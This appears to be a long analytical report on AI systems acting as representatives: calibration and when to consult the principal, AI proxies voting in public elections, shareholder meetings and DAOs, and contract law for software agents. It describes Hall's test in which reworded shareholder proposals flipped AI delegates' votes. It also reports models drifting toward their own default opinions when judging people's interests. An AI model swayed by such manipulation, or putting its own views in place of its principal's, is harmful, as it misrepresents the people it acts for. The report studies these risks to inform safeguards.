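A software representative needs calibrated confidence, not just an average accuracy of 70%, to decide which predictions to act on. Calibrated means that when it reports 90% confidence, it is right about 90% of the time. Suppose two systems each make 100 predictions and get 70 right. One reports 70% confidence every time. The other reports 90% confidence on half of them, where it gets 45 right, and 50% on the rest, where it gets 25 right. Both are calibrated, but the second is far more useful because it can act on the 50 predictions with 90% confidence, making only five mistakes, and ask its principal about the others.

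How confident it should be depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that its prediction is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking the principal. If asking always yields the right answer, the representative should act without asking only when (1 − p)L is less than c, or in other words when

p > 1 − c/L

Suppose the woman is well and an interruption costs her $10 worth of time. If choosing the wrong plumber would cost her $200, the representative should act alone when it is more than 95% sure. If selling her house against her wishes would cost her $40,000, it needs to be more than 99.975% sure, so in practice it should always ask. A system that was 99.99% confident but right only 90% of the time would sell the house, causing her an average loss of $4,000 to save her a $10 interruption.

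Developers often neglect to check calibration. Balch and colleagues reviewed 68 studies that used machine learning to predict how patients would rate their own health after events such as knee surgery, and only 24 tested it. Marchegiani's worry about the P4 is partly about calibration, since its answers would sound equally confident with or without relevant evidence.

Human surrogates have the same problem. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* describes a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of surrogates agreed with the patient about the goals of care, and surrogates' confidence was only weakly related to whether they agreed. *I Wish I Knew* cites research suggesting that end-of-life conversations make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but don't make them more accurate.

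### When the principal cannot be asked

Most proposals for AI representatives rely on the principal to correct mistakes. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) points out in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that developers can evaluate a personal agent against the preferences its principal has expressed. A healthy adult can also check a random sample of her agent's decisions when there are too many to read. If she disagrees with 10 out of 50, she can estimate its error rate at roughly 20% and has a reason to restrict it.

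The woman in the coma can do none of this. In the formula above, the cost of asking her is in effect infinite, so the system would act on its own however low its confidence. It could ask her sister instead, but her sister could also be wrong about what she would want. The system also stops learning from its mistakes, because nobody can tell it which decisions she would have rejected. Earp and colleagues add that even if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants, so her answer would not establish what she would have said before the stroke.

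The best substitute is to test the system while she is still well. Earp and colleagues propose giving competent people hypothetical cases and comparing their answers with predictions made by a P4 and by their relatives. She could do the same at home by having the system predict her answers to 100 questions about her house, money and care before she answers them. The results would show which subjects it predicts well, and she could forbid it to act alone on the rest. Earp and colleagues also mention a proposal for a P4 to draft an advance directive that the person then corrects, so that the directive records the person's own decisions. Someone would have to repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model, and after her stroke they could use only her old answers. The test cannot be used for an infant, who has no answers to compare with the predictions.

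Earp and colleagues want a P4 to predict the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse it. In such a case, a system that succeeded would fail a test based on what she says, and somebody would have to decide which of her answers to count as mistakes.

Her answers may also go out of date. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only 70% of patients' preferences for end-of-life care were stable over time. A system that reproduced an old directive perfectly could be wrong about the patient's later wishes in three cases out of ten. If the woman answers the same questions every few years while she is well, the system can give less weight to the preferences that keep changing. Once she can no longer answer, it should place less confidence in its predictions as her answers get older.

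## Casting votes in public elections

Software that can predict how someone would vote could also cast the vote. No country allows this in elections for public office, but several writers have proposed it since 2018. Their proposals differ mainly in how much they leave to the voter.

### From prediction to legislation

In *Augmented Democracy*, César Hidalgo suggests giving each citizen a "digital twin" that predicts how they would vote on every bill before parliament. The twin would learn from questionnaires, from its owner's corrections and perhaps from what the owner reads and buys. Owners would keep this data in their own storage, choose a prediction algorithm from an open market and switch algorithms whenever they liked. The votes would be unofficial. Each owner would see their own twin's votes, while the public would see only totals, which anyone could compare with what parliament decided.

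*One Person, One Bot*, a short paper, would make an AI agent each citizen's political delegate, as a way of returning to direct democracy.

In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe how AI systems could gradually take over voting for their owners. A system would first advise its owner on candidates, donations and ballot measures. Later it would vote by itself when her past behaviour makes her position clear, and ask her about the rest. Ballots could then contain hundreds of items. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would debate and pass laws in a single legislature, consulting their owners on the issues those owners care about most.

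Small versions of such debates already exist. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, though the agents make no laws.

### The argument and its first premise

The case for letting software vote has four premises:

1. People cannot attend to most of the public decisions that affect them.
2. Software can infer what they think about those decisions.
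3. Casting the inferred votes would give people more say than they have now.
4. The extra say is worth what it costs.

Hidalgo's evidence for the first premise comes from attempts at direct democracy without AI. Madrid let residents decide how to spend €30 million in one round, but few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual website asked citizens about bills for more than a decade and drew only a few thousand votes on each. Hidalgo concludes that people lack time and attention, not a means of voting. The premise is surely true of most legislation, though some people may also have doubted that their votes would change anything.

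Elected representatives already vote on behalf of citizens. Hidalgo points out that if every twin copied the votes of its owner's member of congress, the result would be the same as under the present system. The case for twins therefore depends on their having information about their owners that one representative for a whole district cannot have.

### Views that do not exist yet

The accuracy tests on Brazilian and German voters assumed that each person already had a view to match. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge the objection that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than having them in advance. Someone who leaves the debating to a proxy may never form a view, or may come to accept the proxy's account of what she thinks.

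An experiment in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. In it, 746 Americans divided budgets among priorities in AI safety, using three methods in random order. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing invented people. In another, an AI agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Joining the discussion changed people's preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them.

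The difference is real but small, and some of the change under both methods may be ordinary inconsistency, since few people would divide a budget the same way twice. No participant talked to another person, so the experiment cannot show how much a public debate would change people's minds.

Schneier and Sanders reply that a proxy can check its guesses with its owner. This works when she has a settled view on something close to the question. If the vote is on a rule for licensing delivery drones that she has never thought about, she may have no opinion to predict, and the proxy should then abstain. Hidalgo allows for this. In one of his examples, 30 per cent of users support a bill, 25 per cent oppose it and 45 per cent abstain, so legislators have to rewrite it until it gains enough support. But a proxy that abstains whenever its owner has no view gives her less extra say than the argument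 for proxies implies.

### Whose vote it is

Wasserman and McMahan argue in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status* that a vote is more than the expression of a preference. It is a decision based on a judgement, so someone who votes in another person's interests has not exercised that person's right to vote. Their argument concerns people with very severe cognitive disabilities, but it also applies to a healthy woman whose proxy votes while she is at work.

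Her defenders can answer that she decided when she appointed the proxy, much as someone who always votes for one party has settled many choices in advance. This is a good answer for votes she could have foreseen, but not for a question that arose last week. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* criticizes digital twins for giving people no further say in how they are represented once the twin is built. Hidalgo's twins partly avoid this problem because their owners can correct them. A proxy could avoid it almost entirely by showing her each vote and waiting for her approval, but that requires attention she does not have, according to the first premise.

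Participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 when a single AI model decided. They generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and their ratings of accuracy explained almost none of the gap between the first two scores. People seem to value taking part for reasons other than getting their views across. Even so, participants judged the first two methods about equally fair, and they split evenly on whether they would prefer an agent to a discussion with other humans.

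If proxies debate before they vote, some people may get more say than others. Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented invented people. An agent moved the final budget closer to its principal's wishes if the principal had told it to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, and those that ran on Mistral Large had less. In a legislature like this, a citizen's influence would depend partly on which model she used and how well she instructed it. A system that only counts votes avoids this problem. Limits on speaking might also help, but nobody has tested them.

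Jackson argues in *Public and Private Fiduciaries* that private fiduciary law is a poor model for political office, because a private fiduciary serves identifiable people with identifiable interests, while an official serves a public that disagrees about what its interests are. A legislature of proxies would fill a public office with millions of private fiduciaries. Each could be loyal to its owner while none considered the public as a whole. Many voters do consider it, and will support a tax that costs them money because it helps their neighbours. This is a reason to make political proxies delegate-style, so that they copy their owners' concern for others instead of maximising their owners' welfare.

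### Secrecy, vote-buying and other costs

The secret ballot makes votes hard to buy because the buyer cannot check how the seller voted. A proxy has access to the vote it casts and probably keeps a record of it. A buyer could ask to see that record, or pay the voter to install a proxy that the buyer has set up. An abusive husband could read the record on his wife's phone, and the company running the service might learn how millions of people voted.

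*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) addresses part of this problem. In a liquid democracy, people either vote or hand their vote to another participant. Most such systems show these choices publicly as people make them, so a buyer can demand proof before paying. Li and Pournaras propose encrypting the choices until voting closes, so that somebody under pressure could do as the buyer demanded and then secretly change the vote before the deadline. The system gives up some secrecy afterwards, because it publishes everything under pseudonyms so that anyone can check the count. It also could not hide a vote from the software that chose it.

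Postal voting carries some of the same risk, since a buyer can watch someone fill in the ballot, and many countries accept that risk. But the buyer has to visit each household, whereas someone buying proxy votes could do it through an app. Hackers might be able to take control of proxy votes without paying anyone. Gudiño-Rosero treats attacks on digital twins as one of the three main problems for augmented democracy, alongside representing individuals and representing political organisations.

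More frequent voting may itself be harmful. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* warns that AI could make citizen-initiated referendums so cheap and common that they weaken deliberation and make politics less stable. Schneier and Sanders also worry that people could lose the habit of democracy, but they suggest that the change might be less strange than it sounds, because citizens already leave most decisions to institutions whose workings they never see. The comparison is imperfect because citizens can vote out the people who run those institutions, whereas if proxies cast those votes too, the software becomes part of the check on itself.

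How much these costs matter depends on what democracy is for, and *The Perfect Politician* (2024) observes that proposals to automate politics make different assumptions about this. Someone who values democracy for its results could accept a proxy that votes well, but letting software do the judging defeats much of the purpose for someone who values self-government. The four premises make a good case for advice and for Hidalgo's unofficial predictions, which leave the ballot with the voter. They do not yet justify binding votes, because the inference is least reliable on unfamiliar questions, where people most need help.

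### When every proxy makes the same mistake

Average accuracy can also mislead in an election. Suppose voters favour a referendum by 52 to 48 per cent, and everybody votes through a proxy. If the proxies misread 10 per cent of the voters on each side, "yes" loses 5.2 points and gains 4.8, so it still wins with 51.6 per cent. If the proxies instead share a bias that makes them record 5 per cent of "yes" voters as "no", they make fewer errors overall, but "yes" falls to 49.4 per cent and loses.

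| Type of error | Votes cast wrongly | Final "yes" share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 52% |
| 10% of voters misread on each side | 10% | 51.6% |
| 5% of "yes" voters flipped | 2.6% | 49.4% |

The proxies with the shared bias are right 97.4 per cent of the time, against 90 per cent for the others, but they produce the wrong result. When errors are equally common on both sides, the expected share is

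s′ = 0.5 + (s − 0.5)(1 − 2e)

where s is the true share and e is the error rate. The majority shrinks but survives as long as e is below one half. In a town of 1,000 voters, bad luck with a 10 per cent error rate would still reverse a 52 to 48 result roughly 4 per cent of the time, but in an electorate of a million it would practically never happen. A one-sided bias does not fade as the electorate grows. Here it changes the result once it flips more than about 3.8 per cent of the majority.

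Shared biases of this kind do occur. International IDEA reports that the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots on voting advice shortly before the 2025 election. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 per cent of cases, and in over 80 per cent for one chatbot. They hardly ever suggested some other parties, even to voters whose positions matched those parties perfectly. Newer models may do better, though Gemini's excess of AfD recommendations in Germany was the same type of bias.

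Hidalgo's open market of algorithms would help if the algorithms made different mistakes, but many of them might run on the same few language models. Li and Pournaras similarly point out that when people delegate to one model, a single failure or bias affects all their votes.

Gudiño and colleagues found that adding a model's predictions to a random sample of Brazilians estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone. This is encouraging about overall totals, but it also supports using models to improve opinion polls, which can inform a parliament without casting anyone's ballot.

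### The British rule on voting for someone else

For people who lack capacity, the law in England and Wales separates the right to vote from the power to vote for someone else. Under section 29 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nothing in the Act permits anyone to decide how another person votes in a public election or referendum. The Alzheimer's Society's *Can people with dementia vote?* explains that this applies even to someone who holds a power of attorney and to a deputy appointed by a court to manage the person's affairs.

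People who lose mental capacity keep the right to vote under section 73 of the Electoral Administration Act 2006, according to *Mental incapacity is not a legal incapacity to vote* (2017), a post on the legal blog The Small Places. In reply to an objection about people in comas, the post says that no capacity test is needed to keep them from voting because they are unlikely to turn up at polling stations. The greater danger is that carers wrongly turn people away, which had happened to 17 per cent of the people with learning disabilities in a survey by the charity Mencap.

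A woman in a coma in England would keep her right to vote but have no way to use it. Her sister could sell her house under a power of attorney but could not vote on her behalf, even if she were sure how the woman would have voted.

Ordinary proxy voting differs because the voter makes the decision. The government's guidance, *Voting as a proxy for someone else*, tells proxies to find out beforehand how the person wants to vote. A proxy may act for up to two people, or four if at least two of them are registered from abroad. Hinckley and Bosworth Borough Council's *Voting at the polling station, by post and by proxy* adds that someone without the capacity to vote cannot have a proxy, since the voter must be able to communicate a choice and the proxy must not make assumptions. According to Hounslow Council's *Voting by proxy*, a proxy must also be an adult who is registered and eligible to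 vote, which rules out software.

A British proxy therefore only delivers the voter's choice. An AI proxy that infers how its owner would vote would make assumptions that human proxies are not allowed to make, and one model could make them for millions of people instead of two.

### Nussbaum's guardians

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks a rule like section 29 leaves some citizens out. In *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* (2009), she argues that people with cognitive disabilities are entitled to genuinely equal political rights. Khorasanee and Carter explain in *Supported Voting* that she distinguishes three situations. Some people need only practical adjustments, for example because they have trouble reading. Others have political views that only a few trusted people can understand, so one of those people can pass on their choice. In the hardest case, a person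 cannot form or communicate a political view at all. Nussbaum would let that person's guardian vote in their interests, just as guardians already deal with property and contracts.

Her main reason is that politicians will otherwise ignore these people's interests. She also argues that any ground for excluding them would exclude many other voters, such as those who know nothing about the candidates or defer to someone else.

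Wasserman and McMahan reply that an ignorant voter votes badly, but a person with no capacity for judgement cannot vote at all, so the guardian's vote is the guardian's own act. The right to vote also includes the right to vote foolishly, and a guardian who must protect someone's interests could not responsibly exercise that right for them. Wasserman and McMahan prefer the account of Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who would also have trustees represent such people but admit that this replaces the right to vote.

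Khorasanee and Carter doubt that guardians would represent these interests well. One guardian might support a party that promises more money for disabled people, another might choose tax cuts in the hope of economic growth, and a third might like the spending but distrust the party to manage it. Without oversight, a guardian could also vote for their own interests twice. Khorasanee and Carter add that a single vote almost never changes an election, so the main value of having one is equal standing as a citizen, which people do not gain when others decide for them. Parties might court a large group of guardians who voted alike, which weakens the point about single votes but does not affect the point about standing.

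Their alternative is an aide who helps the person build a political preference out of things they already care about, such as music or kindness to animals. The aide should be a detached professional, not the person's carer, and someone else should regularly inspect the aide's work. Wasserman and McMahan object that if the aide contributes nearly everything, the resulting preference is the aide's, just as a suit is the tailor's work. Khorasanee and Carter answer that a tailor still makes the suit to fit a particular customer. This reply is convincing for a woman with dementia who has lifelong political values but cannot remember the candidates, but much less so for someone who has never shown a preference relevant to politics.

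Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports the aide more clearly than the guardian. It guarantees disabled people political rights on an equal basis with others, including a secret ballot, and lets them have help in voting, at their request, from a person they choose. That wording does not easily cover a guardian who votes for someone who has expressed no choice. Khorasanee and Carter argue that Nussbaum's proposal conflicts with the convention's requirement to replace substitute decision-making with support.

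### Parents voting for children

Children are a much larger group without votes. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents cast votes on their children's behalf, so that politicians would take more notice of the young. Children will live longest with the results of an election, and most parents care about their children's future. But the double-voting problem is worse here, since a mother casting votes for her three children could vote for her own interests four times.

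Wasserman and McMahan use children to test Nussbaum's reasoning. An ordinary 12-year-old has, if anything, a better claim to a surrogate than an adult who cannot form political views, and might learn from having one. But no society provides surrogates for children, and few people think this insults their dignity. Wasserman and McMahan conclude that human dignity does not by itself entail a vote. They also reject the reply that children will vote later, since nobody would tell 30-year-olds to wait until they are 50.

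Schneier and Sanders suggest using AI proxies to speak for children, animals and future generations while laws are being made, without giving them votes. The proxies would resemble the trustees that Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe. Such proxies could bring neglected interests into the debate, and no one would have to treat a proxy's choice as a child's own vote.

### Software in the guardian's place

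Replacing Nussbaum's guardian with software would remove the temptation to use the disabled person's vote for the guardian's own benefit, because software pays no taxes and has no vote of its own. But the company that trains the software has interests, and someone must still decide whether a disabled person is better off with higher spending or lower taxes. Human guardians would disagree about this, so their mistakes would partly cancel out, whereas a single model would tend to apply one answer to everybody.

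Suppose 20,000 people in an electorate of a million have surrogates who vote for them, and the other 980,000 voters split 50.5 to 49.5, a lead of 9,800 votes. Human guardians who divided evenly would not change the result. But if the surrogates are copies of one model that gives 80 per cent of its votes to the losing side, that side gains a net 12,000 votes and wins, and none of the 20,000 could complain that the model had misjudged their wishes.

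The case for letting software vote is strongest for someone like the woman in the coma, who, unlike Nussbaum's hardest case, once had political views. If she had supported the same party for thirty years and discussed every election with her AI system, it might well predict her vote correctly. But it could not know what she would have made of a scandal that broke after her stroke. Someone has to pay her mortgage, or she could lose her house, but no one has to cast her vote, and leaving it unused does her very little harm. Since a dishonest surrogate would also be hard to detect, letting her vote lapse seems the better rule.

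Software would be more useful as an aide. It could explain the parties' policies to a man with dementia and remind him what he had said about them the day before, and he would then make the choice himself. Khorasanee and Carter's requirement of regular inspection would be harder to meet, because an inspector who read those conversations would probably learn how he voted. Inspectors could instead check how the software explains policies to test users, and the man's conversations could be deleted after the election.

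## Casting votes in companies and online organisations

Companies allow people to vote on someone else's behalf far more freely than states do. A share is property and the vote comes with it, so the owner may give the vote to a proxy. A fund manager can vote on behalf of thousands of investors at once. Under a durable power of attorney, the sister of the woman in the coma could vote the woman's shares, but could not cast her ballot in a public election.

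Owners also leave many of these votes unused, since reading the documents takes hours and one small holding almost never changes a result. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that holders of about a quarter of Goldman Sachs's shares skipped a 2025 vote in which many others objected to $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives. Low participation is also a problem in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, for instance on how to spend shared funds. As with shares, members with more tokens usually have more votes.

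Fund managers can't ignore their votes so easily, and most of them hire proxy advisers, firms that research company ballots, recommend how to vote and often handle the paperwork. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate the business. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, a January 2026 speech by Daly, a division director at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, describes how managers came to rely on these firms. In 1988 the Department of Labor declared that voting a pension plan's shares was a fiduciary act, and in 2003 the SEC adopted a similar rule for investment advisers. The duty was meant to protect investors, but managers came to believe that they had to vote on everything, and following a proxy adviser instead of using their own judgement seemed the cheapest and safest way to do it.

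### Proxy IQ

In January 2026 JPMorgan Chase's asset-management business told staff it had stopped relying on proxy advisers for votes at American companies. The memo, quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026), introduced an AI tool called Proxy IQ that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* reports that the bank had already removed the advisers' recommendations from its voting system and was now giving up their vote-management services too.

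Proxy IQ, which does not itself vote, produces recommendations for portfolio managers, according to Private Banker International's summary of the Wall Street Journal's account of the memo. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes a more modest role, in which AI helps to assess filings, collect data and summarise research. The bank's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) leave the decisions to staff. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance unless staff override them, while votes on executive pay and most social proposals are decided case by case. Portfolio managers may also disagree with one another, and in 2025 the bank split its votes on 2,198 of the 100,672 proposals it voted on worldwide.

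The bank has also kept some role for outsiders. Under the April 2026 guidelines, outside voting services still process its voting instructions everywhere and decide some votes for index funds, although Torrenzano (2026) wrote in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that the bank had severed all ties with ISS and Glass Lewis. These services may also decide votes when the bank has a conflict of interest, for example because another part of JPMorgan is advising the company on the deal in question. This exception is sensible, since using an in-house AI tool would not remove the conflict.

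Staff may still have little time to exercise judgement. The bank's stewardship team had 31 members at the end of 2025, or one for about every 3,200 proposals, although portfolio managers and analysts share the work. Daly said in the SEC speech that overriding a default takes effort. He also asked whether clients benefit from a manager's expertise if the manager's votes nearly always match a proxy adviser's standard policy. The same question applies to a manager who nearly always follows Proxy IQ.

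### The 2026 voting season

If advisers were losing influence, their recommendations should have made less difference in 2026. In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues (2026) at Teneo, a consulting firm, checked whether this had happened at the annual meetings of S&P 500 companies between January and June. The table shows how many percentage points more support the average proposal or candidate got when ISS was in favour than when it was against.

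| Type of vote | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | 26 | 28 |
| Shareholders' social proposals | 18 | 24 |
| Shareholders' governance proposals | 35 | 23 |
| Uncontested director elections | 13.3 | 12.6 |

Carter and colleagues conclude that ISS's influence has not waned. The figures are weak evidence for that, because ISS also changed which proposals it supported. It opposed 8.3% of pay plans, down from 9.2% the year before. If it now objects only to the worst plans, other investors would object to them too, and the gap would widen even if nobody read ISS's reports. ISS became less selective about governance proposals, backing 66% of them, up from 55%, and few investors probably liked some of the additions.

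Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs (2026) argue in *2026 Proxy Season Trends* that proxy advisers are losing influence. They point to lawsuits by several states, a hostile executive order from President Trump, decisions by JPMorgan and Wells Fargo to stop using the advisers, and Glass Lewis's plan to drop its standard voting policy in 2027. These are good reasons to expect a decline, but they don't show whether the advisers now sway fewer votes. Crozier and colleagues also work for Innisfree, which companies hire to help win shareholder votes and which gets more business when votes are unpredictable. A better test would compare how JPMorgan's and Wells Fargo's funds voted before and after they stopped using the advisers.

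### An AI representative for each investor

Proxy IQ serves the fund manager, who usually doesn't know what the fund's investors want. Some large managers now let investors choose from a short menu of voting policies, but in Vanguard's pilot programme only 2% of those eligible did so. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor a language model that votes as the investor would. They set out a design and a list of experiments, but have not tested the idea.

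Investors would answer questions when they joined and periodically afterwards, partly in their own words so that the model could learn their reasons. The fund could give these answers to one shared model or fine-tune a model on each person's decisions. Fine-tuning may be more accurate, but a model trained only on someone's environmental votes might be bad at predicting their votes on executive pay. Before relying on either method, researchers would compare its predictions with investors' real votes on past proposals. Investors would then receive a notice of each vote and the reasons for it, and could correct their AI representatives.

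The fund weights each investor's vote by the money they have put in. If investor i has invested sᵢ and the model gives a probability pᵢ that they support a proposal, then

estimated support = (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Suppose a fund has three investors. The first has invested $10,000 and is 90% likely to support a proposal, the second has invested $30,000 and is 60% likely, and the third has invested $60,000 and is 40% likely. Weighted by investment, estimated support is 51%. Fulay and colleagues would also allow the fund to round each probability to a yes or no before adding them up. The first two investors then count as "yes" and the third as "no", so support falls to 40%. A fund that casts all its shares with the majority would vote "yes" under the first method and "no" under the second. If the probabilities are well calibrated, 51% is the better estimate, and a fund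 that divided its shares in proportion to estimated support would avoid most of the problem.

Later versions might predict how an investor would vote if they had more time and knowledge. Such a prediction would be harder to check, because an investor who disagreed with it could not tell whether it was wrong or based on better information. In the experiment with invented voters, which Fulay also led, when models judged people's long-term interests, their answers shifted towards the models' own default opinions. An older alternative is an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors who hear from experts and write guidelines for the fund. These investors would actually deliberate, but almost none of the fund's other investors would take part.

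Fulay and colleagues accept that delegation could make investors less engaged, but argue that most investors hardly vote now and so have little influence to lose. This argument is strong in the case of fund investors, whose votes the manager now casts without asking them. Their description of AI representatives as "incorruptible" is less convincing.

### Hall's delegate

Political scientist Andrew Hall found that such representatives can be rather easy to corrupt, and describes the test in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, a Free Systems newsletter article written after the JPMorgan news. Hall gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 an account of Hall's views on how companies should be run, including a preference for transparency and a suspicion of concentrated power. The delegate then considered a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human-rights risks in its AI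 systems. It recommended voting "no", as Hall would have, and gave Hall's reasons. That is impressive for a divisive proposal, but it is only one vote.

For a larger test, Hall instructed another model, Claude Sonnet 4, in ISS's principles, such as holding boards accountable and tying executives' pay to performance. It agreed with ISS on more than 90% (at least 32) of 35 real proposals. With so few proposals, the rate over a longer run could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%.

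The score should also be compared with that of a simple rule, as in the study of Brazilian voters. Carter and colleagues report that ISS backed 13% of social proposals in 2026, so a program that answered "no" to all of them would have matched ISS 87% of the time. In 2023 and 2024 ISS backed 46%, and the same program would have matched it only 54% of the time. Hall's proposals came from "recent years", so 90% could be a good result or an ordinary one, depending on the mix of proposals.

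Small changes to the instructions, such as emphasising "stakeholder accountability" instead of "long-term shareholder value", noticeably changed how often the system agreed with ISS. Hall concludes that managers do not escape ideology by replacing an adviser with software, because somebody must still choose the software's principles.

Hall then reworded some proposals without changing the actions requested of the company. The personal delegate switched to supporting the Microsoft proposal, and Hall took about ten minutes to find a way to fool it. The system given ISS's principles was harder to sway than a model without them, but it also reversed its vote on a proposal about Disney's diversity programmes.

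Hall concedes that capable models often recognise such tampering, and that the change to the Disney proposal would look out of place in a real one. Both models are also now several versions old. But someone trying to win a company vote may have millions of dollars at stake and months to experiment, and a single successful change could sway every investor who uses the same model. Hall recommends treating AI as one adviser among several and warning users whenever a slight rewording would change the AI's recommendation. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, an investor in blockchain companies.

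### Voting agents for DAOs

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed giving every DAO member a personal AI model trained on that member's values. According to Rodrigues (2026), these agents would vote on thousands of routine decisions and refer only critical ones to their owners. The earlier rule for when to ask the principal also depended on the agent's confidence.

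Buterin would protect voters with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets people prove they are entitled to vote without revealing who they are. This would make it hard for someone bribing or threatening a voter to check how that person had voted. When a decision involves confidential material, such as job applications or legal disputes, agents could assess the material without exposing it on a public blockchain (CoinDesk, 2026). They might use multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly process data that none of them can read in full, or a protected area inside a processor. As in public elections, a vote buyer could still pay members to install the buyer's own agent.

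Personal agents would weaken large token holders only where those holders win because few others vote. Suppose a few large holders own 30% of a DAO's tokens and always vote together, while only a tenth of the remaining tokens vote. For every 100 tokens, the large holders cast 30 votes and everyone else casts 7. If agents raised turnout among the others to half, the others would cast 35 votes and could win. If the large holders owned 60%, they would win even if everyone else voted.

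In September 2025, in remarks quoted by ForkLog, Buterin had warned that people would inevitably try to trick any AI that allocates funding. Personal agents divide the power among many owners, but every agent reads the same proposals, so Hall's problem remains. Hall mentions that NEAR, another blockchain project, is also building AI delegates for DAOs. Such delegates may have fewer organisations to serve than their designers hoped, since Fortune (2026) reported in June that large holders often decide DAO votes and that founders and investors had become disillusioned with DAOs.

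### An owner who cannot be asked

Most of these designs assume an owner who can step in. ExxonMobil lets small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with its board at every future meeting, and Crozier and colleagues note that these shareholders still receive the documents and can vote differently at any time. A woman in a coma could not do so, and if her instruction remained in force, her shares would be voted with the board until someone with authority over them cancelled it. She also could not answer a voting agent that referred a critical decision to her.

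JPMorgan's arrangement suits her better, because the software advises a person who has the authority to vote. Her sister could fill that role under a durable power of attorney, using an AI system to summarise the documents and recommend a vote. The sister's aim would also be fairly clear in most company votes. She should protect the value of the shares, which may have to pay for the woman's care, unless the woman had held strong views about, say, weapons or the climate. A trustee voting shares for an infant would also aim to protect their value.

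Tampering is more dangerous for the sister than it was for Hall, who knew the right answer and saw at once that the delegate had changed sides. She may not know how the woman would have voted on Microsoft's human-rights report. She could ask the system to judge a short, neutral summary of each proposal as well as the original text, and look more closely whenever the two recommendations differed. She could also check the recommendations against those of a second model from another company.

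She could also skip minor votes. Daly noted that even a professional manager may abstain when voting would cost the client more than it is worth. Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* reports that the SEC's staff were still working on policy in this area at the time of Daly's later remarks. AI makes reading a proposal almost free, but somebody still has to check the recommendation, which is rarely worthwhile for a few hundred dollars' worth of shares. But if a takeover vote could change the value of half her savings, her sister should read the documents herself or pay someone to do it.

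DAO tokens would be harder to protect. A company keeps a register of its shareholders, but a DAO typically accepts a vote from whoever controls the cryptographic key to the tokens, and cannot detect that their owner is in a coma. An agent that held the woman's key could go on voting for years without anyone's permission. Buterin's privacy measures would make this harder to discover, because they would hide her votes from her sister as well as from people offering bribes. While she is still well, she would need to give someone she trusts access to the agent's records and the power to take back the key.

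## Making contracts and managing property

Somebody has to keep the woman in the coma insured and pay her mortgage. Her AI system already has her passwords and payment cards, so it could go on ordering repairs and renewing policies. Whether those contracts would bind her depends on rules that legislators wrote for much simpler machines.

### How software binds its user

The main American rule comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent is any program that can start or answer a transaction without human review, such as one that sends a carmaker's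 orders to a supplier's computer. Massachusetts's version, the General Court's *Section 14*, uses the same wording as the model.

NCCUSL's commentary calls an electronic agent a tool and makes its user responsible for the results. Despite the name, it is not an agent in the legal sense. If the woman's software orders a boiler, the law treats the order as if she had typed it herself. The seller does not have to prove that she wanted that boiler, because the necessary intention comes from the way she set up and used the program. The drafters also foresaw programs that learn from experience, and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent with them in mind.

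The comparable international rule is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on trade law published with a guide for countries that want to adopt it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who is treated as having taken an automated action. If they have not agreed, it is the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, the guide suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A company that only hosts the woman's software would therefore not normally become the buyer of her boiler, though she could still have a claim against the company if the software was defective.

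### When the software gets it wrong

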